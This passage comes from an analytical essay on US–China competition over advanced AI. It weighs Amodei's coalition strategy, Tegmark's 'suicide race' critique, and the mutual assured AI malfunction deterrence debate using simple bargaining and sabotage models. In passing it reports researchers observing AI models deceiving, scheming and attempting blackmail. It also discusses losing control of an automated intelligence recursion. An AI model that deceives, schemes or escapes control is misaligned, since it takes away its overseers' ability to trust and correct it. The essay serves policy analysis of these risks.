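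Libya's experience supports both sides of the argument. In December 2003, after years of sanctions, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and Western governments ended his isolation. The offer worked, although the American invasion of Iraq earlier that year may have helped. In 2011, NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 deal as a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's treatment of his own people, which is the kind of conduct Amodei wants the coalition to resist.

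But autocrats sometimes accept offers from people who hope to change their political system. Amodei mentions that American policymakers once expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer. China accepted many conditions to join the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its leaders apparently believed they could manage the political effects, and the Communist Party did remain firmly in power. Trade also made China stronger, so joining didn't require them to give up future bargaining power.

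### Tegmark's "entente delusion"

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), published soon after Amodei's essay, Max Tegmark questions whether an AI lead would be usable at all. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to save time. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose disastrously, whichever finishes first.

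If he is right, the coalition's military threat is much weaker. Suppose the coalition has a 90 percent chance of winning a war if it can control its AI, gets nothing if it cannot, and loses 0.2 by fighting either way. With perfect control, war is worth 0.7 to it, which is more than the 0.5 it already has. If the chance of keeping control is only 75 percent, war is worth 0.475, and China can again ignore the threat. Chinese leaders might still fear an American system that nobody could control and might try to stop the project, but making concessions to Washington would not protect them from such a system.

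Tegmark's objection applies less well to weaker systems. He classifies today's military AI as "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. A lead in drones or cyber defense could therefore give the coalition some leverage long before anyone built AGI. His objection is strongest for the most advanced systems, which the coalition would need for the overwhelming superiority Amodei has in mind.

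In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei in effect replies by rejecting the idea that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks this idea rests on vague reasoning about incentives, and that people who don't build AI systems every day often underestimate how easily a neat theory about them can turn out to be wrong. But he agrees that AI is hard to control, citing researchers' observations of models deceiving, scheming and attempting blackmail. He regards misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a real risk.

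Amodei and Tegmark therefore disagree mainly about how likely a loss of control is and what would happen if democracies held back. Amodei thinks authoritarian governments would continue anyway, and he finds a world under AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay thought this comparison of dangers was the crux. Someone who expects permanent dictatorship unless democracies win will accept a much higher risk of losing control than someone who thinks dictatorship is less likely.

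This defense explains why a democracy might want to race, but it doesn't restore its leverage over China. A government may reasonably accept a 25 percent chance of losing control of its AI to avoid Chinese domination, and still be unable to use that AI to frighten China into a deal.

Tegmark's own proposal doesn't need a lead. He wants the United States and China each to allow tool AI that meets national safety standards and to ban AGI until someone can show it is controllable. He notes that regulators already demand numerical evidence for other dangerous products, such as evidence that a jet engine's failure rate is below 0.0001 percent per hour. Governments adopted such standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own citizens, and he expects them to do the same for AI. The two countries would then have reason to coordinate their standards and press other countries to follow.

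This would avoid the need to get a concession from China, because each government would act in its own interest. But like the restraint that Katzke and Futerman recommend, it depends on both governments believing that AGI is more dangerous to them than useful. A ban would also be hard to define. Another reader pointed out that people could use a controllable AI assistant to help build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban unrestricted assistants too.

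A RAND study gives Amodei's approach some theoretical support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games. When Root adds growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, conditions for cooperation between the players can emerge. In that case, a shared danger would produce the cooperation that Amodei expects from military superiority.

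### From a bargain to containment

Amodei published his next major essay on the subject after *Machines of Loving Grace*, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, following the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Many people took R1 as evidence that American export controls had failed. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost but roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. He thought the real test would come in 2026 or 2027, when building AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

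He said that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He wasn't sure how long such a lead would last, but thought AI's ability to improve AI might make it permanent.

Amodei's description of the first outcome complicates the assumption that an AI lead gives bargaining power. He thought that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If so, the United States would need part of any AI lead to offset those advantages, and only the rest would give it military superiority and therefore leverage.

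The essay contains no offer to China and mentions neither the carrot nor the hope that adversaries would eventually give up competing. In 2024, denying China chips was the first step toward a bargain, but here its purpose is to keep China from gaining military dominance.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was much more pessimistic about an agreement. If democracies stopped or slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He argued that AI is too valuable to them and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt, so he didn't see "how we could possibly convince them to stop".

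This does not strictly contradict his hope from 2024, because in January 2026 he was discussing an agreement to slow down, whereas the earlier essay imagined isolated adversaries facing a much stronger coalition. But both of his reasons also apply to the earlier bargain. China would be giving up the same valuable technology, and somebody would still have to verify that it had stopped.

In his blog review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is fair for export controls and the dangers of autocracy, but less so for the settlement, which had been the last step of the original plan. On the LessWrong copy of the review, a reader asked whether Amodei might not yet have the evidence that would persuade China to stop, and how he could find it. Clear evidence that advanced AI systems were escaping human control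 might persuade Chinese leaders where American military strength would not.

Amodei also suggested another use for the lead that, like Aschenbrenner's planned pause, requires nothing from China. He thinks cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment could slow autocracies for a few years at most, because after that they will make their own. Democracies could "spend" this time building AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. But Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even the export controls this plan depends on.

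The same essay gives China reasons to fear an American lead. Amodei worries that powerful AI could be used against democracies to find their nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate their nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He recommends that democracies with nuclear weapons make them more secure. Chinese planners could worry about the same attacks from the United States and secure their own weapons, which would reduce what the coalition could gain by threatening China. Amodei also warns that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence still works could be destabilizing.

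Amodei returned to the coalition idea in much more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He proposes that coalition members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other, coordinate safety rules and speed up each other's approval of new drugs. He still thinks a large lead would be overwhelming, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

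The conditions for joining also changed. Under the 2024 proposal, countries had to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, and adversaries had to stop competing. Under the 2026 proposal, members would have to meet the coalition's standards and reject AI-powered repression, but each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". These terms might attract a moderately authoritarian country that does little high-tech surveillance, but the Chinese government would find them much harder to accept. Members would need safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a guarantee that anyone in a legal dispute with the government has access to AI as good as the government's.

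Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants the coalition to be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the governments that remain committed to repression. The strategy could therefore succeed without China agreeing to anything, which avoids most of the problems with the 2024 bargain. But containment must continue for as long as those governments last, and Amodei expects the chip restrictions to hold China back for only a few years.

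## March 2025: the argument that rivals will sabotage a leader

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected China to see a large American lead coming and eventually accept terms. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in March 2025, agreed that such a lead would be decisive but expected China to attack the project producing it. They thought the resulting standoff, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), could keep the peace for some years if governments managed it well.

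### What a rival would fear

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from much better drones or a cyberweapon able to disable a whole country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every hidden submarine and missile launcher, and could then decide what happened to other states.

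In the bargaining model, a strategic monopoly and a lesser military advantage both raise the leader's chance of winning (p), but only the monopoly also greatly lowers its cost of war (c_L) against a nuclear power. Amodei's "robust military superiority" could mean either.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the most likely route to a monopoly as an "intelligence recursion", its term for the fully automated AI research that Aschenbrenner also expected. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. The paper compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. This comparison overstates the role of technology, since Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox weakened the Aztecs.

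A recursion could also endanger other countries if it went wrong. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes losing control of a full-speed recursion as "highly likely and the default" with today's safeguards. China would therefore have reason to fear an American project whether it succeeded or failed, whereas a failed American nuclear bomb would not have harmed the Soviet Union.

Even a believable American promise to treat China well would be worth nothing to China if the Americans lost control of their own AI system. This is a problem for any plan that relies on American promises.

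### Why they call sabotage the default

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of ways a government could interfere with a rival's project, from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Protecting a project would be much harder. No current defense can protect above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders, or threaten something else that the leader values.

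For these reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious later that month on the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said he was describing where the world might be later and didn't think the idea was on China's radar yet. Data centers may already be vulnerable, but this deters the leader only if it expects a rival to exploit the vulnerability.

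### The case against an American monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They argue that lifting all restrictions would put dangerous AI in the hands of terrorists. They also argue that a voluntary pause would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that they had stopped. The third strategy is a single project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues associate with the US-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project.

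"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a compound in the American desert, with the government directing AI chips to it under the Defense Production Act. The paper argues that satellites would spot the compound easily, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that it would be vulnerable to attack. It also argues that China would not "sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates". The objection applies better to Aschenbrenner's plan than to the commission's recommendation, which asked for AGI rather than superintelligence and did not mention a monopoly.

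*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a diagram of how a US project to build superintelligence might turn out, with four kinds of ending: escalation, human extinction, the United States crushing China, and the United States being crushed. Even if China did not sabotage the project and the Americans kept control of the AI's recursive self-improvement, the paper predicts a severe crisis if no superweapon resulted, because Beijing would condemn the attempt itself. None of the endings is a negotiated settlement. Leaving that out seems too pessimistic, since a believable promise from the leader could still produce one. But the diagram is a useful corrective to the 2024 texts, which say little about any ending except a settlement.

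On the podcast, Hendrycks also gave a simpler reason to doubt the monopoly plan. The United States could not count on a large lead, because competition with China had become much closer over the previous year.

### When sabotage pays

Let r be the chance that sabotage works, and k what attempting it costs the rival, including the risk of retaliation. Let L be what the rival would lose if the leader's project succeeded. As before, k and L are fractions of the prize. Sabotage pays if:

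r·L > k

If the rival holds half of the prize and expects to lose all of it, L is 0.5. With k at 0.1, sabotage is then worthwhile once r exceeds 0.2. If the rival would lose only 0.1, sabotage is never worthwhile, because even certain success would save only 0.1, which equals k.

| What the rival would lose (L) | Chance of success needed if k = 0.1 | Chance of success needed if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
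| 0.1 | Sabotage never pays | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The more a project threatens a rival, therefore, the worse the odds the rival will accept to stop it. American officials who describe AI as the key to global dominance raise Beijing's estimate of L, so the beliefs that are supposed to make China concede also make sabotage more attractive.

The last column shows a problem. If hidden sabotage has very little downside for a rival, it can be worthwhile even against projects that threaten the rival only slightly. A government might then interfere with ordinary commercial AI constantly.

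The risk that the United States will lose control of its AI makes L harder to reduce. Suppose the United States convinces China that China will get 0.4 of the prize, so China would lose 0.1 if all went well. If China also sees a 20 percent chance that the Americans will lose control and that it will lose its entire half, its expected loss rises to 0.18. Sabotage would then be worthwhile if it had at least a 56 percent chance of working.

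### Whether the threat stops the leader

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a destabilizing project. That depends on the leader's own calculation. Let G be what the leader gains if its project succeeds, and s what it loses if a rival sabotages it, compared with never having started. The leader goes ahead if:

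(1 − r)·G > r·s

With r at 0.4 and G at 0.5, the left side is 0.3, so the leader goes ahead unless it would lose more than 0.75 from being sabotaged. The rival's threat is believable because sabotage would gain it 0.2 and lose it only 0.1. The leader can know this and still decide that the project is worth the risk, which leads to an attack instead of a standoff.

A loss of 0.75 is more than everything the leader held at the start. Losing a few data centers would be a serious loss, but probably a much smaller one than 0.75 for a government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes RAND researchers, who point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged.

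The rival could raise s by threatening to retaliate against other targets, but this would also make a wider war more likely and so raise its own cost, k. MAIM's supporters have not been consistent about whether it includes retaliation. The authors' op-ed in TIME warned that a rival's bid for superintelligence would "provoke retaliation", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja wrote six months later that MAIM does not depend on it. Without retaliation, the threat has to deter mainly by being very likely to work:

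| Chance that sabotage works (r) | Cost of being sabotaged needed to deter the leader (s), with G = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

Repeated attempts make sabotage more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of working and the results are independent, three attempts have a 78 percent chance of at least one success. The leader would then hold back if it would lose more than about 0.14 from sabotage. But real attempts are not independent, since a government that discovers one will look for others. Sabotage may also only delay the leader. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to the Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example of covert sabotage.

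A more valuable lead makes deterrence harder. If G and L both rise from 0.25 to 0.5, sabotage becomes worthwhile for the rival at half the previous chance of success, and the penalty needed to deter the leader doubles.

Fear of losing control has the opposite effect on the leader, making it easier to deter. Suppose the leader sees a 20 percent chance that the project will escape its control and that it will lose the half it already has. Its expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and a loss of 0.45 would now deter it. If it thought the odds of keeping control were even, its expected gain would be zero and it would not need deterring.

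Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Deterrence must also work in both directions. If the leader thinks that holding back will let China win the whole prize, its own gain from going ahead rises from 0.5 to 1. With r at 0.4, the loss from being sabotaged would have to exceed 1.5 to deter it. American restraint therefore depends on confidence that the United States, or someone else, could stop a Chinese project too.

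### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make it common knowledge that they are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, and to agree on what the steps of escalation mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They recommend better cyber capabilities, to avoid the need for physical attacks, and data centers far from cities, to protect civilians if physical attacks do happen. They also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless governments and extremists, whom threats might not deter.

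Another recommendation is that governments agree not to fortify their data centers. It is modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the United States to protect its data centers against sabotage. If that protection cut r from 0.8 to 0.4, the cost needed to deter an American project would rise from 0.13 to 0.75. Protection might also leave China with only the most dangerous options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which compares deterrence with racing, warns that if other kinds of sabotage became difficult, deterrence would depend on ballistic missile attacks and be dangerously unstable.

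Some of these measures also make sabotage easier, which again puts ordinary AI services at risk. The proposed answer is inspection by AI systems, which might one day examine a data center's code and report only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. Governments could also have joint off-switches for dangerous projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". This leverage comes from the ability to do damage, so a country that is behind in AI can have it too. If China could reliably disable American data centers, a larger American lead in models would help Washington get better terms only if better AI also made those data centers much easier to defend.

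Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope that growing wealth will improve relations until governments can agree to let AI develop better AI slowly, under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. This agreement would resemble parts of the offers that Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed, but it would depend on each side's ability to stop the other.

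### Projects that a rival may not see

In the cases discussed so far, the rival knows whether there is a project to sabotage. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied what happens when the rival may not know. Earlier theories of preventive war mostly treated shifts in power as something that happens to states, for example through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make.

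In their model, one state decides whether to invest in greater power, and the other may or may not detect the investment. The second state then chooses between peace and preventive war. A scholar whose account of the 2003 Iraq War they had challenged replied on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. He said the model's key innovation was the time lag between the investment and its effect on the odds of victory, which gives the second state time to attack.

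If the other state can see the investment decision perfectly, the result is peace. The threat of preventive war deters large, rapid shifts in power, while smaller ones are not worth a war. This is close to the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. But if the investment might stay hidden, a government may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

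The sabotage example shows how this could happen. Suppose sabotage works 90 percent of the time and would mean a loss of 0.25 for the leader. The leader won't start a project that its rival is sure to detect. But if the rival detects only half of all projects and attacks only those, the chance of successful sabotage falls to 45 percent, and starting one becomes worthwhile.

The rival then can't feel safe just because it has found nothing. With k at 0.1 and L at 0.5, it should attack without evidence if it still sees more than a 22 percent chance of a hidden project. If it put the chance at 50 percent before looking, finding nothing would lower that only to 33 percent, so it would attack.

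If sabotage worked only 40 percent of the time, the rival would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the project exists. More reliable sabotage therefore makes it easier to justify attacking on suspicion, and some of those attacks will hit countries that have no such project. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program.

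This is a strong argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and a warning against expanding cyber capabilities without them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that a sabotage regime would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's AI development and enough ability to sabotage it. Satellites can find a huge data center, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI.

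AI also fits the earlier theories in that companies will keep improving their models and buying chips for commercial reasons, even if no government seeks dominance. Threatening sabotage might deter a government project, but deterring a whole industry from growing would be much harder.

### Competing without provoking an attack

The third part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, after deterrence and keeping AI from terrorists, is competitiveness. The paper recommends that the United States and its allies make AI chips at home, secure their supply of drones, use AI in military command and cyber operations, and make immigration easier for AI scientists. According to the paper, producing chips at home would help countries "improve their bargaining power". The paper therefore accepts the assumption that strength in AI brings leverage when the advantage is an ordinary one.

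Hendrycks tried to reconcile the two ideas on the podcast. He expected competition to continue in robotics, chips and drones, while governments prevented each other from racing to superintelligence. He compared this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union still competed but neither sought a nuclear monopoly.

The sabotage condition gives this distinction some support. With k at 0.1 and r at 0.4, a rival will tolerate any advantage that deprives it of less than 0.25 of the prize, so the leader can compete up to that point without provoking sabotage. If better cyber capabilities raise r to 0.8, the limit falls to about 0.13, so a stronger deterrent leaves less room for competition.

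Chips are the hardest case. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips a country has, and the same chips could run a recursion. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could start a recursion with a great advantage, even if it had been using them for something else. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

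Much of the advice on chips in "Superintelligence Strategy" is defensive. The paper warns that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's chip supply and could give China a decisive advantage. Replacing a factory in Taiwan with one in Arizona would reduce that danger without necessarily widening the US lead over China.

They also point out that a superintelligence might design a missile defense that would take a long time to build, and that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War but Germany made better use of them in the Second. Both are good reasons to value factories and capable armed forces. The possible delay in building a defense also makes a sudden monopoly less likely, because a rival might still have time to attack after the leader built superintelligence.

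The op-ed in TIME is harder to reconcile with mutual deterrence. It describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and urges the United States to threaten rivals' destabilizing projects. If Washington used such threats to preserve a large American lead, Chinese leaders would have little reason to see the arrangement as mutual, and they would have the same grounds to threaten American projects.

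## How likely a losing rival is to attack: analyses of 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to sabotage any project heading for a decisive lead, while Aschenbrenner expected China to see such a lead coming and still wait for an offer. Since early 2025, analysts at RAND and elsewhere have tried to work out what a government in China's position would do.

### When a preventive attack makes sense

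Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when fear of a rival's AGI would lead to war. Their working paper later appeared under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in his newsletter. Each has a rough counterpart in the bargaining model:

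| Variable | Counterpart in the model | What would make an attack more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | How far and how fast the leader's chance of winning rises | AGI quickly brings explosive growth and decisive weapons, and whoever gets it first stays ahead |
| How well prevention would work | The chance that sabotage succeeds (r) | Progress depends on a few huge data centers |
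| What prevention would cost | The cost of attacking (k) | The attack would probably not grow into a general war |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | How much the leader is expected to take later | The leader seems bent on destroying the rival, or on making excessive demands |

A government is most likely to attack if it believes that AGI will put it permanently at the mercy of a hostile enemy, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will stay limited. Burdette and Demelash write that such leaders "might roll the iron dice". The risk depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces. If this takes many years, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to gamble on war.

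Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This is awkward for both sides of the earlier debate, because the state that already had AGI would be more likely to attack than its rival.

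One plausible reason for this is that a government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one that is falling behind can only guess. Another is that the leader may have better cyber weapons by then. Suppose each side would lose 0.5 of the prize if the other's project goes as it fears, and would lose 0.1 by attacking. The laggard sees a 40 percent chance of the outcome it fears, and its sabotage would work 40 percent of the time. An attack would save it 0.08 on average, which is less than it would lose by attacking. The leader is 90 percent sure that a second AGI would end its advantage, and its sabotage would work 70 percent of the time, so an attack would save it about 0.32 on average.

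Chinese leaders could follow this reasoning too. If they expected the United States to attack Chinese data centers once it had AGI, they would have another reason to act before then.

Some Americans are already thinking about such attacks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, makes this sound more definite than it is. Stokes wants the government to study the feasibility of strikes alongside diplomacy, spying and cyberattacks, and he warns that strikes could lead to a general war. He has in mind a surprise breakthrough that puts China ahead. Stokes, a former White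 House official, is therefore considering for the United States much the same response that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a losing China.

### Putting numbers on China's response

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews the literature on MAIM and reduces the argument to three premises, with his own probability for each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

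1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this about 70 percent.
2. If so, China will take action against American AI projects. He counts this premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and gives it about 60 percent.
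3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He again gives about 60 percent.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM describes what will happen. That is a different question from whether China will attack. His first two numbers imply a 42 percent chance of Chinese attacks serious enough to cause a six-month delay. All the possible outcomes can be worked out in the same way:

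| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The settlement Aschenbrenner hoped for belongs mainly in the second row, where China is frightened but doesn't do much damage. On these numbers, its chance would be lower than the row's roughly 28 percent, because the row also includes failed attacks and cases in which China neither attacks nor concedes. In the 17 percent case, the US and China, both nuclear powers, are in a serious conflict over AI.

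Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but he also says the 60 percent figures are conditional on the earlier premises. If they are, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are related. But people find it hard to estimate conditional probabilities and may instead judge how plausible each claim sounds on its own. If Delaney estimated the three figures that way, the chance that all three premises hold could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

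The three premises seem likely to be positively correlated, since a China that was sure it faced disempowerment would attack harder and so be more likely to make the United States stop. Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing takes superintelligence very seriously, and that the premises have probabilities of 95, 90 and 90 percent if it does and 45, 30 and 30 percent if it doesn't. The averages are still 70, 60 and 60 percent, but the chance that all three hold is about 40 percent, instead of the 25 percent it would be if they were independent.

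Halving any one of Delaney's numbers halves the result, to about 13 percent, but the effect on the chance of serious attacks depends on which number is halved. If the first premise is only 35 percent likely, that chance falls from 42 to 21 percent. If the United States is half as likely to back down, the chance of serious attacks stays at 42 percent in this calculation, and the chance that they occur and the United States does not back down rises from 17 to 29 percent. Delaney notes that China might then be less willing to attack in the first place. He adds that if Washington were sure that China would attack and that the United States would have to back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

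His readers disagreed in both directions. One put the premises at 90, 95 and 70 percent, or about 60 percent combined, but was thinking mainly of cyberattacks and other low-level sabotage. The same reader gave direct strikes only about a 20 percent chance. Another thought the first premise was much less likely than Delaney did. This reader argued that China's leaders are fairly old party officials who would find the idea outlandish without clear evidence, and that Chinese technology executives will always be able to tell them that China is only slightly behind.

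### What China might do, and why it might hold back

Delaney lists six kinds of attack and thinks each is much less likely than the one before. The first three are cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, unattributed sabotage (such as paying American criminals to cut cables), and assassinations of leading researchers. The last three are conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes on AI facilities, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

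Conventional strikes on the US mainland are especially dangerous because, as Delaney points out, the United States seemingly could not tell whether China's long-range missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A strike meant only to destroy a data center might look like the start of a nuclear war.

Small covert attacks are safer for China but less likely to achieve much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects. He thinks that crippling the large American AI sector by physical force would take more than a few small attacks. Mueller also doubts that AI weakens deterrence in general. Wars between states are rare even though hostile governments are common, partly because leaders usually avoid risks they know to be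 large.

China could also follow closely behind. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what it could, and rely on being better at applying the technology. In that case espionage would be a priority and sabotage would be counterproductive, since it would damage the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it can't compete in AI.

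Delaney nevertheless found the basic argument for attacking quite strong. In a separate essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he applies Fearon's two main explanations of war to AI. One is private information. A government can't easily tell how capable a rival's AI systems are, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves, so governments may disagree about who would win a war.

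The bargaining model shows how large such a disagreement must be to prevent a deal. Suppose war would leave each side worse off by 0.2 of the prize. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9, it will want at least 0.7 of the prize. If the rival puts the leader's chance at only 0.4, it will concede at most 0.6. No division satisfies both, though they would agree on one if they had the same information. In this example, they fail to agree whenever the leader's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.4 above the rival's estimate of that same chance.

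More information would usually help, but Delaney warns that a rival that learned how advanced the leader's AI was might attack at once rather than concede more. The reason is the commitment problem, Fearon's other explanation for war, which Delaney considers the more important one for AI. Other countries could not hold a state with a decisive strategic advantage to its earlier promises, and Delaney puts the chance that unilateral superintelligence leads to such an advantage at over 50 percent. A reader who had spent some time on the question put it below 10 percent, mainly because a rival's nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralize.

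The difference between those two estimates could decide whether a government attacks. Suppose, as in some of the earlier examples, that sabotage works 40 percent of the time, that the attacker loses a tenth of the prize's value by trying, and that a decisive American advantage would take away China's half of the prize. Sabotage is then worthwhile if China thinks the chance of such an advantage is above 50 percent. A government that shared Delaney's view would be close to attacking, but one that agreed with his reader would not consider it.

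Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's capabilities. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Such a race would reduce the risk of war through miscalculation, but it would also make power shift more quickly, which makes the commitment problem worse. Her advice therefore works best if governments mainly misjudge each other, and is bad if they correctly see a decisive shift coming.

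### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Several critics doubted that threats of sabotage would work as Hendrycks and colleagues hoped. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expressed these doubts in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. Wildeford and Delaney, who were both at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did so in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, also wrote a critique. Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025.

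One objection is that nobody knows which step in AI development would trigger an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, and Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power gradually, so that no single step would seem to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a suitable red line, and that vague threats can work too. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

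That comparison is a little too favorable, because a national blackout would be sudden and obvious to everyone, whereas companies hand research over to AI one task at a time. Delaney's example of Russia and NATO is closer. Russia doesn't know which drones or jets NATO would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would never shoot. A vague threat can make a rival more cautious without stopping it.

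Abecassis added that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time to respond but would also cover more ordinary commercial work, which American companies would be much less willing to give up.

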